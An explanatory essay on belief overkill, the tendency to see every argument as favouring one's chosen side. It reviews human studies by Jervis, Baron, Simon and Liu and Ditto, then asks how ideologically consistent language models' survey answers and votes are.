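# Belief overkill in language models: do they put every argument on one side of a contested issue?

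## What is belief overkill, and when is it a mistake?

Belief overkill is the tendency to see every argument about a decision as supporting the option one already favours, until that option seems to have no real drawbacks. The political scientist Robert Jervis illustrated it in 1976 with the Cold War debate over a ban on nuclear weapons tests. Supporters of the ban believed that testing was a serious danger to health, that it would not lead to much better weapons, and that it was a source of international tension. Opponents usually believed the reverse on all three points. Yet the questions are independent. The health effects of fallout are a medical matter, for example, and have no bearing on whether more tests would improve a warhead.

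The psychologist Jonathan Baron (2009), in *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments*, borrowed the term from Jervis and applied it to voters. On his account, once people lean toward one option in a decision that matters to them, they adjust their other beliefs until none counts against it. In an example he takes from Ellsworth and Ross's research on capital punishment, people who think execution is inherently immoral also think it does not deter crime, while people who think it is justified as retribution think it does.

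Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue about almost any policy on request. Jervis asked whether all the arguments in the test-ban debate fell on one side and, if so, whether they should have. We can ask the same about language models' answers.

Some alignment between beliefs and policy is reasonable, because people choose their policies partly on the strength of such beliefs. If eight citizens each held a different one of the eight possible combinations of answers to the three test-ban questions, and each backed the policy that most of their answers favoured, four would back the ban. Only one of those four would have all three answers on the ban's side, and the other three would each concede a point to the opponents. A public that judged the questions separately would contain many such people. They were scarce in the debate Jervis described, so the sign of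 overkill is a correlation among the beliefs themselves, beyond the link between each belief and the policy.

Uncertain evidence makes the adjustment easier. Data on cancers among people living downwind of the tests would take years to collect, and in the meantime, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, people who thought testing was imperative could play down the harm. But a person could support testing and still admit the harm. When President Kennedy announced new American tests in 1962, he found it "deeply regrettable" that even one more person's health might be at risk, according to Time magazine's *The Atom*.

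A leader who cannot make that kind of admission may decide badly. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes statesmen who see little hope of a diplomatic settlement and expect their military position to worsen. They may exaggerate their chance of winning a war now to avoid accepting that they have no good option. Their estimate rises only because they are so pessimistic about diplomacy, which has no logical bearing on whether an immediate attack would succeed. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a related danger in its review of Jervis's 1976 book: policies that pursue too many objectives at once often achieve none of them.

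### Why a policy debate should have costs on both sides

A policy has many effects. A higher minimum wage, for example, affects the pay of people who keep their jobs, the number of jobs, and prices. We can write the policy's overall value as a sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and so on, where each x is the size of one effect (positive if good, negative if bad) and each w is the importance a person attaches to it. Some x's can be positive while others are negative. Two people can agree on every x and still disagree about the policy because their w's differ.

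Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, contrasts such choices with questions of simple fact. Life on Earth either arose by natural selection or it did not, and if it did, most of the strong evidence should support that answer. This is because, on the Bayesian definition, an observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. There is no similar reason to expect the arguments about an action with many consequences to fall mostly on one side. The test-ban case contains both kinds of question. The evidence on fallout and health might well be lopsided, and so might the evidence on weapons, but one could favor a ban while the other counts against it.

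Yudkowsky's example is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for shops that could sell otherwise banned products. Yudkowsky agreed there were excellent arguments for the idea, including individual liberty and bureaucrats' career incentives to prohibit things. He then said that some poor, badly educated mother of five would buy a quack remedy containing sulfuric acid and die. Some listeners took this as an argument for regulation. He meant it as a prediction that both sides ought to accept, since a supporter of the shops can agree that she will die without deserving it and still think the benefits are worth it.

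A reader commented on the essay that if only one side in a public debate volunteers the facts that hurt it, the audience hears an unbalanced case, so it may be sensible for an advocate to keep quiet about them. That is a fair argument for one-sided speech, but it gives advocates no reason to stop believing those facts, since they can know them privately without mentioning them.

We also have reason to expect costs on both sides of a contested issue, meaning a question of policy or morals on which informed people disagree and no answer is generally accepted. A proposal that is worse than its rival on every count tends to drop out of debate, because nobody has a reason to defend it, whatever weights they use. The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a similar observation about American politics in *The Rational Partisan*. Liberals and conservatives agree that slavery should be illegal and that interracial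 marriage should be legal, so these no longer look like political issues. The questions still in dispute are therefore a skewed sample, with more real trade-offs than policy questions in general. The selection is imperfect, since a bad proposal can survive because a small group profits from it or because the facts remain unclear.

A policy's costs and benefits still need not balance. Yudkowsky warns against choosing the midpoint between the two most publicized positions, because one policy can be much better than another, and if none ever were, nobody could decide anything. He criticizes people for thinking the trade-offs are much more one-sided than they are.

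### When aligned beliefs are reasonable

Philosophers have mostly discussed alignment across issues, asking why someone's view on guns should predict their view on abortion. Hrishikesh Joshi (2020), in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, lists nine disputed American issues that he considers orthogonal, meaning that a position on one does not commit a person to a position on any other. In a survey of 406 people that he cites, answers on the minimum wage and on police treatment of African Americans correlated at 0.441, about as strongly as height and weight do among male college students. Joshi thinks this should trouble partisans. If one side is right about all the disputed issues, the other side must be wrong about all of them, and ignorance alone does not produce that result, since someone guessing at true-or-false physics questions gets about half of them right.

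A shared value can explain some of the pattern. Joshi describes a libertarian who thinks the state should provide police, courts and little else. His views on public healthcare, unemployment insurance and subsidised housing all follow from that principle, so it isn't suspicious that they agree. A principle that explains the whole set of liberal or conservative positions is harder to find. Hedden points out that belief in small government is hard to reconcile with a legal ban on abortion, and that religious belief has little bearing on climate policy. Baron notes that sympathy for the vulnerable could lead someone both to oppose abortion and to want help for the poor, a combination that neither American party offers.

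Changes over time also count against a deep connection. In American election survey data that Baron analysed, opposition to abortion had almost no correlation with Republican identification in 1972 (−0.050) and a positive one in 2004 (0.192). Over the same period, the correlation between opposing abortion and opposing a government guarantee of jobs and living standards went from −0.025 to 0.119. The 2004 correlations are small, but a timeless shared value should have produced positive correlations in 1972 as well.

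Within a single issue, a shared value is an even weaker reason for all of a person's beliefs to favor one side. It can link judgments about what ought to happen, but it can't establish facts. For example, believing that execution is wrong in principle is no evidence about whether it deters murder.

A person's factual beliefs can reasonably line up on one side when they come from the same source. Finnur Dellsén's *Interthematic Polarization* gives the example of Ann and Bill, who disagree about whether humans cause climate change. Ann thinks Bill is wrong, so she puts his error down to faulty reasoning or misleading evidence. Either fault could well affect his other opinions, since people tend to reason in similar ways about different subjects and to get their news from the same places. Ann therefore has some reason to discount what Bill tells her about vaccine safety, and to listen more to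 people who agree with her about the climate. If everyone does this, opinions on unrelated subjects become correlated without anyone being irrational. Dellsén concludes that the failure may lie in social structures rather than in individuals. The argument depends on Ann's starting belief being reasonable, and on the two subjects sharing sources or habits of reasoning. A source can also report each fact accurately but leave out every drawback of the policy it favours, and if Ann relies on that source, her beliefs will leave them out too.

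Hedden goes further and argues that belonging to a cluster of opinion can be a good sign. In his model, independent-minded people each have a probability p > 0.5 of answering any question correctly, and their errors are independent. The probability of one particular set of answers with m right out of n is pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, which is highest when every answer is right. With seven questions and p = 0.6, a person has a 2.8% chance of getting everything right and a 1.9% chance of giving any particular set of answers with one error. In a large population, the biggest cluster of independent thinkers therefore gets every answer right, and any other cluster consists of people who copied an opinion leader.

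The conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions, especially that independent thinkers do better than chance on every political question. The model also doesn't justify belief overkill. If we apply it to the separate factual questions within one issue, competent people should again tend to agree on the true answers, and when a policy has real drawbacks, some of those answers count against it.

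Finally, an option may really be better on every count, but Gregory Lewis (2016), in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, explains why it is rarely the best on every count. He imagines a man who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts and then, when a friend says she cares about human welfare, argues that it is the best way to promote that too. Even when two measures of merit are correlated, the option that is best on one is rarely best on the other. For example, the fastest servers in tennis are not the best players. This happens because other factors also matter, and because people who push one measure to its limit usually sacrifice something else.

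Agreement is less surprising when there are few options or when the measures are closely related. On a policy question with only two answers, three independent considerations that are equally likely to go either way will all favour the same answer a quarter of the time, and six will do so about 3% of the time. Someone who finds three arguments on one side may simply be right, but has more to explain if every consideration on every issue favours the same side. Lewis also cautions that someone can be biased and still be correct, so aligned beliefs are a reason to re-examine the arguments but do not refute them.

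Whether alignment is a mistake therefore depends on its cause. A belief about deterrence is justified if it rests on evidence about deterrence, or on a source that has such evidence. The person is making a mistake if they would reverse that belief after changing sides on the death penalty for some unrelated reason. Baron's experiment with invented political candidates looked for that kind of dependence.

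### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Much of the research on the politics of language models is about properties other than belief overkill. The table uses the minimum wage as an example to show how the properties differ.

| Property | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right leaning | The direction of someone's positions | Ann wants a higher minimum wage and holds mostly liberal views. |
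| Ideological consistency | How far positions on different issues fall on the same political side | Ann also wants stricter gun control, legal abortion and a carbon tax. |
| Alignment of arguments within one issue | How far the separate considerations all support one verdict | Ann thinks a higher minimum wage would raise incomes, cost no jobs and leave prices alone. |
| Logical coherence | Freedom from contradiction | Ann does not also hold that a higher minimum wage would cost jobs. |

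Political scientists also call ideological consistency "constraint." Someone with high constraint may readily admit the costs of each policy they support, and so show no sign of belief overkill. Someone who mixes left-wing and right-wing positions has low constraint, but shows signs of overkill if they see no drawback to any of them.

Checking for logical contradictions doesn't identify belief overkill either. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates incoherence with someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not. The test-ban supporters did not contradict themselves, since testing could have been dangerous, useless and provocative at once. It is also consistent to say that a higher minimum wage would eliminate some jobs and that the government should raise it anyway. People sometimes experience this kind of conflict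 as inconsistency and try to get rid of it. Coherence pressure is a name for whatever pushes separate judgments toward agreement with one another and with an overall verdict, whether in a person or in a model's outputs.

### What "belief" means for a language model

To build a chat model, developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is roughly the next word. This base model can continue a text plausibly but has had no training as an assistant. In instruction tuning, the developers train it further on example answers so that it responds to questions and requests. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the chat model so that its answers score higher. Raters can reward an answer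 for being truthful, but also for being helpful, concise or elegant.

Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a base model may have none, because it is trained to match text and truth helps with that only incidentally, whereas later training that rewards truthfulness could produce internal states that do count as beliefs. One can study how a model's arguments align without settling this. Here, "belief" means what a model tends to answer when asked about a claim. Hase and colleagues (2021) used a similar definition in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* and counted a belief as changed when the model's output changed. They acknowledged that this misses cases where the probabilities behind an answer shift but the most likely answer stays the same.

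The pattern also depends on whether one measures stated beliefs or behavior. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), persuasion with relevant facts changed the stated beliefs of OpenAI's GPT-5 in up to 72.7% of cases. The choice of persuasion technique significantly affected the tested models' stated beliefs but not their behavior.

A written argument is one-sided if it gives the considerations for one side and omits or discounts those for the other. But a user may have asked for a one-sided text, and a text may mention a cost only to rebut it. The scoring guide in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) credits a chatbot for real trade-offs only if it presents them as trade-offs and not "just as a weapon". Its example of a good answer concedes that a policy may reduce teenage employment while raising incomes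 for others, and dismisses neither effect.

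## What produces it in people?

A researcher who wants to know whether people adjust a belief to fit a verdict has to change the verdict and keep the grounds for the belief the same. Baron did this with invented political candidates. Shortly after the 2004 American election, he paid 171 people four dollars each to complete an online questionnaire. Each of its 36 pages described two candidates who differed only on one moral issue, such as abortion or the teaching of creationism, and one non-moral issue, such as the inheritance tax or fuel-efficiency standards. Baron paired each of six moral issues with each of six non-moral issues, so every issue came up six times.

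He also gave the candidates positions that didn't follow party lines. One was always conservative on the moral issue and liberal on the other issue, and the opponent was the reverse. On a typical page, one candidate favored both higher taxes on high incomes and a constitutional amendment defining marriage as between a man and a woman, and the opponent opposed both. Participants said which candidate they preferred, and then which candidate each issue on its own led them to favor.

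Someone who strongly supports the marriage amendment and is prone to belief overkill should rate the tax increase more favorably on a page that pairs it with the amendment than on pages that pair it with a moral position they dislike. Baron predicted each rating from the person's ratings of the other issue on the five other pages where it appeared. He left out the rating from the same page because people sometimes give the same answer twice in a row out of habit.

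The effect Baron found was small. On a scale from −2 to 2, for each one-point rise in a person's rating of the moral issue, their rating of the non-moral issue rose by 0.094 (p = .0011, so a result this strong would be very unlikely if there were no real effect). People at opposite extremes on the moral issue would differ by less than 0.4 points on the non-moral one. For each one-point rise in the non-moral rating, the moral rating rose by only 0.011 (p = .0507). Baron did not match the two sets of issues, so the difference between these coefficients is no evidence that moral views generally have more influence.

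Participants sometimes counted a position in one candidate's favor even though, on average, they counted it against the other candidates who held it, or did the opposite. Fewer than 6% of judgments were reversals like this, but when a participant strongly favored a candidate, 83% of the reversals went that candidate's way. These cases are the most direct evidence in the experiment because they show the same person judging the same position differently. A general leaning to the left or right can't explain why someone would count a tax increase in favor of one candidate and against most of the others.

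Participants also differed widely in how much conflict they accepted, which Baron measured as the share of pages on which the two issues favored different candidates. Because every page mixed the parties' positions, a consistent partisan who cared about all the issues would score close to 1. The mean was 0.33; a quarter of participants scored about 0.07 or below, and a quarter scored about 0.56 or above. A low score can reflect overkill, but someone who is neutral on an issue, or who really does combine conservative morals with liberal economics, will also see little conflict.

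Still, people who accepted less conflict showed a larger overkill effect. The simple correlation narrowly missed statistical significance (r = −.15, p = .058), but the relationship became significant (−0.14, p = .0058) when Baron controlled for speed, because people who hurried tended to rate both issues alike. The small average effect therefore seems to combine many people who hardly adjust their judgments with some who adjust them noticeably.

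Baron suspects that the same process helped reshape American opinion over several decades. The abortion correlations rose as part of a wider pattern in the election surveys, which had 2,705 respondents in 1972 and 1,212 in 2004. In the table, a positive number means that conservative answers went together, with Republican identification counted as conservative.

| Pair of answers | 1972 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
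| Party and abortion | −0.050 | 0.192 |
| Party and government health insurance | 0.195 | 0.374 |
| Party and guaranteed jobs | 0.206 | 0.463 |
| Abortion and government health insurance | 0.063 | 0.101 |
| Abortion and guaranteed jobs | −0.025 | 0.119 |
| Health insurance and guaranteed jobs | 0.331 | 0.497 |

He thinks opponents of abortion joined the Republicans over that issue and then adopted the party's economic positions, on which they would otherwise have been neutral. People changing parties could explain the first row of the table without anyone changing their mind about a policy, but it can't explain the link between views on abortion and views on jobs, which doesn't involve party. For that link to appear, some people must have changed their opinions, or new voters must have formed theirs differently. Shared sources of information could also have produced the link, so the surveys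 are weaker evidence of belief overkill than the experiment.

### Preferences that shift before the choice

Baron asked for the overall preference first on each page, so his results don't show whether people adjust their judgments before or after they decide. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, measured preferences at several points during a choice between two jobs. Before seeing any offer, 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles rated how desirable and how important various job features were. They then read about offers from two department store chains. Splendor offered a private office and an 18-minute commute, but paid $600 below the industry average and gave little vacation. Bonnie's Best paid $800 above the average and gave more vacation, but the job came with a cubicle and a 40-minute commute.

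The researchers told half the students that Splendor was in a fun part of town and Bonnie's Best in a dull industrial one, and told the other half the opposite. Most students chose the job with the better location, 92% when it was Splendor and 72% when it was Bonnie's Best. There is nothing wrong with this, but the students also rated the chosen job's other features higher than before and the rejected job's lower, although a good neighborhood is no reason to find a private office more pleasant.

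The students' ratings and eventual choice were also more closely correlated after they saw the offers. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely a group of answers go together, rose from −0.22 to 0.48.

In a second experiment, with another 80 students, the researchers removed the difference in location and told the students to postpone their decision because a corporation might buy one of the companies and eliminate its new jobs. The students rated the features again while they waited. The ratings of those who eventually chose Bonnie's Best had already shifted in its favor. On an index that combined desirability and importance, with lower numbers favoring Bonnie's Best, their average went from −0.11 at the start to −0.23 during the wait and −0.27 after the choice. The ratings of students who chose Splendor hardly changed during the wait (0.07 to 0.08) and reached 0.11 after the choice.

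So the evidence for an early shift comes mainly from one of the two groups. It still counts against the psychologist Leon Festinger's version of cognitive dissonance theory, in which people start to reduce the conflict among their attitudes only after committing to a decision.

Simon and colleagues found no outright reversals, such as a student coming to prefer a lower salary. They had seen larger shifts in earlier experiments on legal cases, perhaps, they suggest, because legal arguments are more abstract and ambiguous. In work with Keith Holyoak that Dan Simon (2004) describes, the researchers changed the information about one point in a case, and more people decided for the side it helped. People also changed their views on all the other points, including some unrelated to the one that had changed. Policy arguments are probably closer to legal ones, since two forecasts of a tax's effects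 are harder to compare than two salaries.

### How a verdict can change its own arguments

These researchers explain the shifts with a constraint satisfaction model, a network whose units represent the arguments and the options. Units that fit together strengthen each other, and units that conflict weaken each other. The network adjusts them all until they settle into a stable state. Because the links run both ways, each argument and the verdict affect each other.

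In the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, by contrast, a policy's effects determine its value, and the value does not affect the effects. The same is true of many simple decision rules that psychologists have proposed. Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler (2009) note in *Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks* that in those rules a person's trust in one cue does not depend on what the other cues show.

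An example with made-up numbers illustrates the verdict's influence. Suppose a person is judging two arguments about a policy. The evidence on the first favors the policy (e₁ = 0.6), and the evidence on the second counts mildly against it (e₂ = −0.2). The person's verdict v is the sum of their judgments of the two arguments, a₁ + a₂. If they judged each argument only on its evidence, the verdict would be 0.4 and the second argument would still count against the policy.

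If the verdict influences the judgments, so that each a = e + 0.3v, the person first forms a verdict from the evidence, then re-judges the arguments in light of it, and repeats.

| Round | First argument (a₁) | Second argument (a₂) | Verdict (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.72 | −0.08 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.79 | −0.01 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Final | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

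We can also find the final values directly by adding the two judgments, which gives v = 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.6v, so 0.4v = 0.4 and v = 1.0. The first argument is then 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and the second is −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1. The second argument started out against the policy and now supports it, and the verdict is 2.5 times the 0.4 that the evidence justifies. In effect, the person has counted the first argument twice, both on its own and as a reason to think better of the second.

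The judgments also depend on each other in a way the evidence doesn't support. If new research reduced e₁ to zero, the verdict would settle at −0.5 and the second argument at −0.35. The person would now see the second argument as a serious objection instead of a point in favor, without having learned anything about it.

If the feedback is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the verdict settles at 0.5 and the second argument at −0.15, so the person still sees that argument as a drawback but underrates it. The second argument's sign changes here only when the feedback is stronger than 0.25. Baron found small shifts and few reversals, which looks more like weak feedback.

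Simon and colleagues call the process adaptive because it lets people reach a confident decision when the considerations are complex and point in different directions. In the first job experiment, students rated their confidence at more than 4 out of 5, although each offer had two good features and two bad ones apart from its location. Such confidence may be harmless in someone who has to take one of two jobs, but it is more of a problem in someone who later has to notice that a policy is going wrong.

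### Feelings and moral judgments

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argue in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that a general feeling of liking or disliking can influence people's arguments in the same way as a considered decision. They wanted to explain why people who think a technology is risky also tend to think it has few benefits. They point out that in reality riskier things should, if anything, have greater benefits, because societies tend to prohibit things that are both dangerous and useless.

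In their first study, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and solar power. Some had as long as they liked, while others had about five seconds per item. For each item, the researchers correlated perceived risk with perceived benefit across students. The correlation averaged −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. The researchers take this as a sign that people rely more on an overall feeling when they have no time to analyze. The difference was less clear when they calculated the correlation within each student's ratings instead (−0.33 without time pressure and −0.45 with it).

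Their second study tested this more directly. Students read a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, they lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text gave no information about benefits. But the texts moved the rating they were meant to move in only half of the 657 cases. Within that half, the other rating shifted in the predicted direction 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the opposite way 23%.

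Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated this study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*. Reading about high risks lowered perceived benefits by about 1.0 point, and reading about low risks raised them by about 0.7. Reading about high benefits lowered perceived risk by about 0.6, but reading that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it riskier.

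The replication therefore supports most of the pattern. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that feelings cause the pattern. People might infer one rating from the other, or they might take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

Moral judgments seem to affect factual beliefs in a similar way. When Nebraska's legislators banned the death penalty in 2015, over the governor's veto, supporters of the ban argued that executions were both wrong and useless as a deterrent. The governor thought executions were consistent with Catholic teaching and good for public safety. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto discuss this example in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* and note that neither side saw a trade-off. In *What Is Right Is Right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto call constructing factual-sounding justifications for a moral view "factualization".

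Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, asked more than 1,500 people about the death penalty, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching high school students about condoms. They first asked how moral each policy was regardless of its consequences, for example whether the death penalty would be wrong even if it prevented violent crime, and then asked what consequences people expected. On all four issues, people who thought a policy was inherently wrong also tended to expect more drawbacks and fewer benefits from it. The link was stronger among people who held their moral view with more conviction, claimed to know more about the issue, or were more conservative.

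The same thing happened with an imaginary case in which pushing a large man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save several lives. People who thought pushing him was wrong also thought he was less likely to stop the trolley.

These correlations could have a reasonable explanation. People may think the death penalty is wrong because they believe it doesn't work, and find it hard to set that belief aside when asked. To test this, Liu and Ditto tried to change only people's moral views. Participants read an essay arguing that the death penalty was inherently right or inherently wrong, with no mention of deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other consequence. The essays changed participants' factual beliefs as well as their moral views. Those who read that the death penalty was inherently wrong became more inclined to think that it killed innocent people and failed to prevent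 crime.

This experiment comes closer than the surveys to showing belief overkill within a single issue, because a purely moral argument changed people's answers to factual questions. However, readers may have taken a persuasive essay as a hint that the facts also supported the author's side.

### Being harder on unwelcome evidence

People can also hold on to a conclusion by judging the evidence against it more harshly. The best-known demonstration is a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, which Guess and Coppock (2020) re-examined in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* Lord and his colleagues chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford students who had answered a survey. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deterred murder and the other that they did not. They then rated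 both studies on a scale from −8 to 8.

On average, supporters rated the study that found deterrence 1.4 for how convincing it was, and the other study −1.8. Opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1. Both groups also thought the study they agreed with was better conducted. Lord and his colleagues called this biased assimilation.

Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got much the same result. Some of this skepticism is defensible, since a person with good reasons to believe in deterrence also has some reason to suspect an error in a study that contradicts it. But people may look for errors only in evidence against their view. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and made more effort to refute them.

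Lord and his colleagues also suggested, more boldly, that balanced evidence drives people apart. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty said they had come to favor it more, and opponents said they had come to favor it less. That claim has not held up well. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that such polarization occurs but is infrequent.

Guess and Coppock point out that every student in the original experiment read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no group to compare them with. They randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, and found that people on both sides changed their beliefs in the direction of the evidence they read. For example, each study against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in it by about half a point on a seven-point scale. People can therefore judge evidence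 unfairly and still learn from it, which limits how far biased assimilation can push all of their arguments onto one side, at least when they read the contrary evidence.

### Rival explanations

Baron did not try to separate the possible causes of belief overkill, and he discusses some that don't depend on a general pull toward coherence. The first is self-deception. He imagines a woman who opposes abortion and likes a candidate for sharing that view, but then finds that the candidate also wants to raise taxes. To avoid the inconsistency, she looks for reasons to raise taxes. She finds some and becomes more favorable to the increase, without allowing for having looked on only one side.

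The rest of this explanation could apply to a language model, even though a model has no obvious wish to avoid inconsistency. A model produces each token based on the text so far, including its own earlier sentences. If it begins an answer by supporting a tax increase and then lists reasons for it, its next judgment is based partly on those reasons. Like the voter, it may not correct for having left out the reasons against.

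Baron also suggests that people may see politics as persuading others, and may think an argument persuades best when every point supports the same side. He doubts that this explains his own results, because his participants had no reason to persuade anyone to support an imaginary candidate. He also doubts that the strategy works, since many people may find a speaker more convincing if she acknowledges arguments on the other side.

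This explanation has a plausible counterpart in models. Campaign speeches and opinion columns are often written to persuade, and a model trained to predict such text could learn to put every argument on one side without trying to persuade anybody.

Some people may also believe that good thinkers are sure of their conclusions and feel no conflict. A model could learn that standard from its training text, or from human raters who prefer one-sided answers.

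Constraint satisfaction is harder to apply to language models. They are also networks of connected units, but that alone doesn't show that their verdicts change their judgments of separate arguments. A model might say that the death penalty deters murder whenever it has defended the penalty as just, only because human authors often make the two claims together. Candidates like Baron's would help distinguish these explanations, because they combine positions that partisan writers rarely defend together.

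## Are models more consistent across political issues than voters?

Language models' answers to survey questions fall on one political side more often than the typical American voter's do, and about as often as a strong partisan's. The main evidence comes from *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Its revised version places 43 models on the same scales as members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and 60,000 voters.

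The voters had answered the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a national survey. The researchers took 46 of its questions, on subjects such as abortion, gun control, immigration and healthcare. They told each model to pretend to be a US voter and reply with a single word, usually "Support" or "Oppose". This format is called a forced choice because the model must pick one of two stated positions.

### How response variance works

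The researchers coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. This variance equals 1 − m², where m is the respondent's average answer, so it is 0 for someone whose answers all fall on one side and 1 for someone who splits them evenly.

For example, the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave the conservative answer to 8 questions and the liberal answer to 38. Its average was (8 − 38)/46, or −0.652, so its response variance was 1 − 0.652², or about 0.57.

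If the variance is V, the share of answers on the respondent's more common side is (1 + √(1 − V))/2.

| Group | Response variance | Approximate share of answers on one side |
|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.79 | 73% |
| Weak partisans | 0.75 | 75% |
| Strong partisans | 0.61 | 81% |
| Models (mean) | 0.60 | 82% |

The conversion from variance to share is exact for a single respondent but only approximate for an average. Two models with variances of 0.2 and 1.0 have a mean variance of 0.6, which converts to 82% of answers on one side. But the first model puts 95% there and the second puts 50%, so their true average is about 72%. Converting an average variance can only overstate the share, so the real figures for partisans and models may be somewhat lower.

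Models are only modestly more consistent than voters. The median voter gives about 34 of the 46 answers on one side, and a model with the mean variance gives 37 or 38. In an earlier version of the paper, about 12% of voters were more consistent than the most consistent model.

These figures don't fit the paper's abstract, in which Aldahoul and colleagues attribute the models' small overall lean to offsetting extreme views, "much like moderate voters". On the survey, the models are as consistent as strong partisans. The title's description, "usually ideologically inconsistent", is also hard to defend if the models are compared with voters, though it is fair if they are compared with politicians.

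When each question has only two possible answers, response variance depends entirely on how far a respondent's average leans. A model that gives 82% liberal answers counts as consistent by definition, so its liberal lean and its consistency are the same finding. Response variance also doesn't explain why the answers fall on one side. If the liberal answer to most of the questions were also the popular one, a model that always chose the popular answer would look like a committed liberal.

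Aldahoul and colleagues also used a second measure, based on an item-response model, a statistical method common in educational testing. It estimates how well each question separates liberals from conservatives and then where each respondent stands. The researchers treated a more precise estimate of a respondent's position as a sign of inconsistency. Inconsistent people are easier to place because most of the survey's questions distinguish among people near the middle, so it locates moderates more precisely than partisans. Strong partisans scored about 4.5, weak partisans 5.4 and the median voter 5.6. The models covered roughly the same range as the voters. Many were toward the consistent end, and a small cluster resembled the median voter.

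The second measure is a weak check on the first. In this kind of item-response model, two people who answer every question and are placed at the same position get the same precision, whichever answers they gave. The second measure therefore also mostly reflects how far someone is from the center.

### The exceptions, issue by issue

A model that puts 82% of its answers on one side still puts eight or nine on the other, and these can be concentrated in one or two subjects. Aldahoul and colleagues scored each model separately on each issue, on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. The table shows models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft.

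| | Gun control | Police | Abortion | Immigration | Climate | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | −0.02 | −0.52 | −0.34 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.21 |
| Grok 3 | 1.05 | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.50 | 0.13 | −0.21 |
| Phi 3.5 MoE | 1.13 | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.65 | −0.21 |

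GPT-4o comes closest to a party loyalist, scoring at or to the left of the average strong Democrat on every issue. The others are liberal on healthcare but more conservative than the average strong Republican on guns. Of the 39 models with issue scores, 32 have the same healthcare score, and 20 are more conservative than the median voter on gun control. So models depart from liberal positions much more on some issues than on others.

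But each score is based on only a few questions (six for abortion and four for immigration), so one or two answers can change it a lot. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.70 on abortion with the 2022 questions but −0.21 with questions from the 2024 survey. Mistral Nemo, which was strongly liberal on healthcare and strongly conservative on policing, was the main example of a model with mixed extreme views in the earlier version of the paper. The revised issue scores omit Mistral Nemo and three other models because they often refused to answer, gave unstable answers or were sensitive to the order of the options. The general pattern of exceptions is therefore more reliable than any one model's profile.

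### Bills and court cases

The researchers also asked the models to vote on bills as members of the House of Representatives and to decide cases as Supreme Court justices. They coded each vote as +1 if it matched how most Republicans voted and −1 if it matched how most Democrats voted. The median variance of a model's votes was 0.66 on bills and 0.99 on cases, so a typical model sided with the same party on 79% of bills but only 55% of cases.

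Politicians and judges were far more consistent. The median variance was 0.19 for members of Congress and 0.30 for justices, equivalent to siding with their own party or bloc about 95% and 92% of the time. But these figures measure something slightly different, because many Supreme Court decisions are unanimous, and a justice who joins one counts as loyal even though the vote doesn't distinguish liberals from conservatives.

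Aldahoul and colleagues attribute the models' scattered votes to the wording of bills and cases, which rarely makes clear which answer is conservative. A survey question about banning assault rifles does make this clear. If they are right, models may be following recognizable political cues. A model that has read many partisan arguments could learn which positions usually go together and, once it recognizes which side a question belongs to, give the matching answer. But three base models in the same paper split their survey answers more evenly than their instruction-tuned versions, so learning from text can't be the whole explanation.

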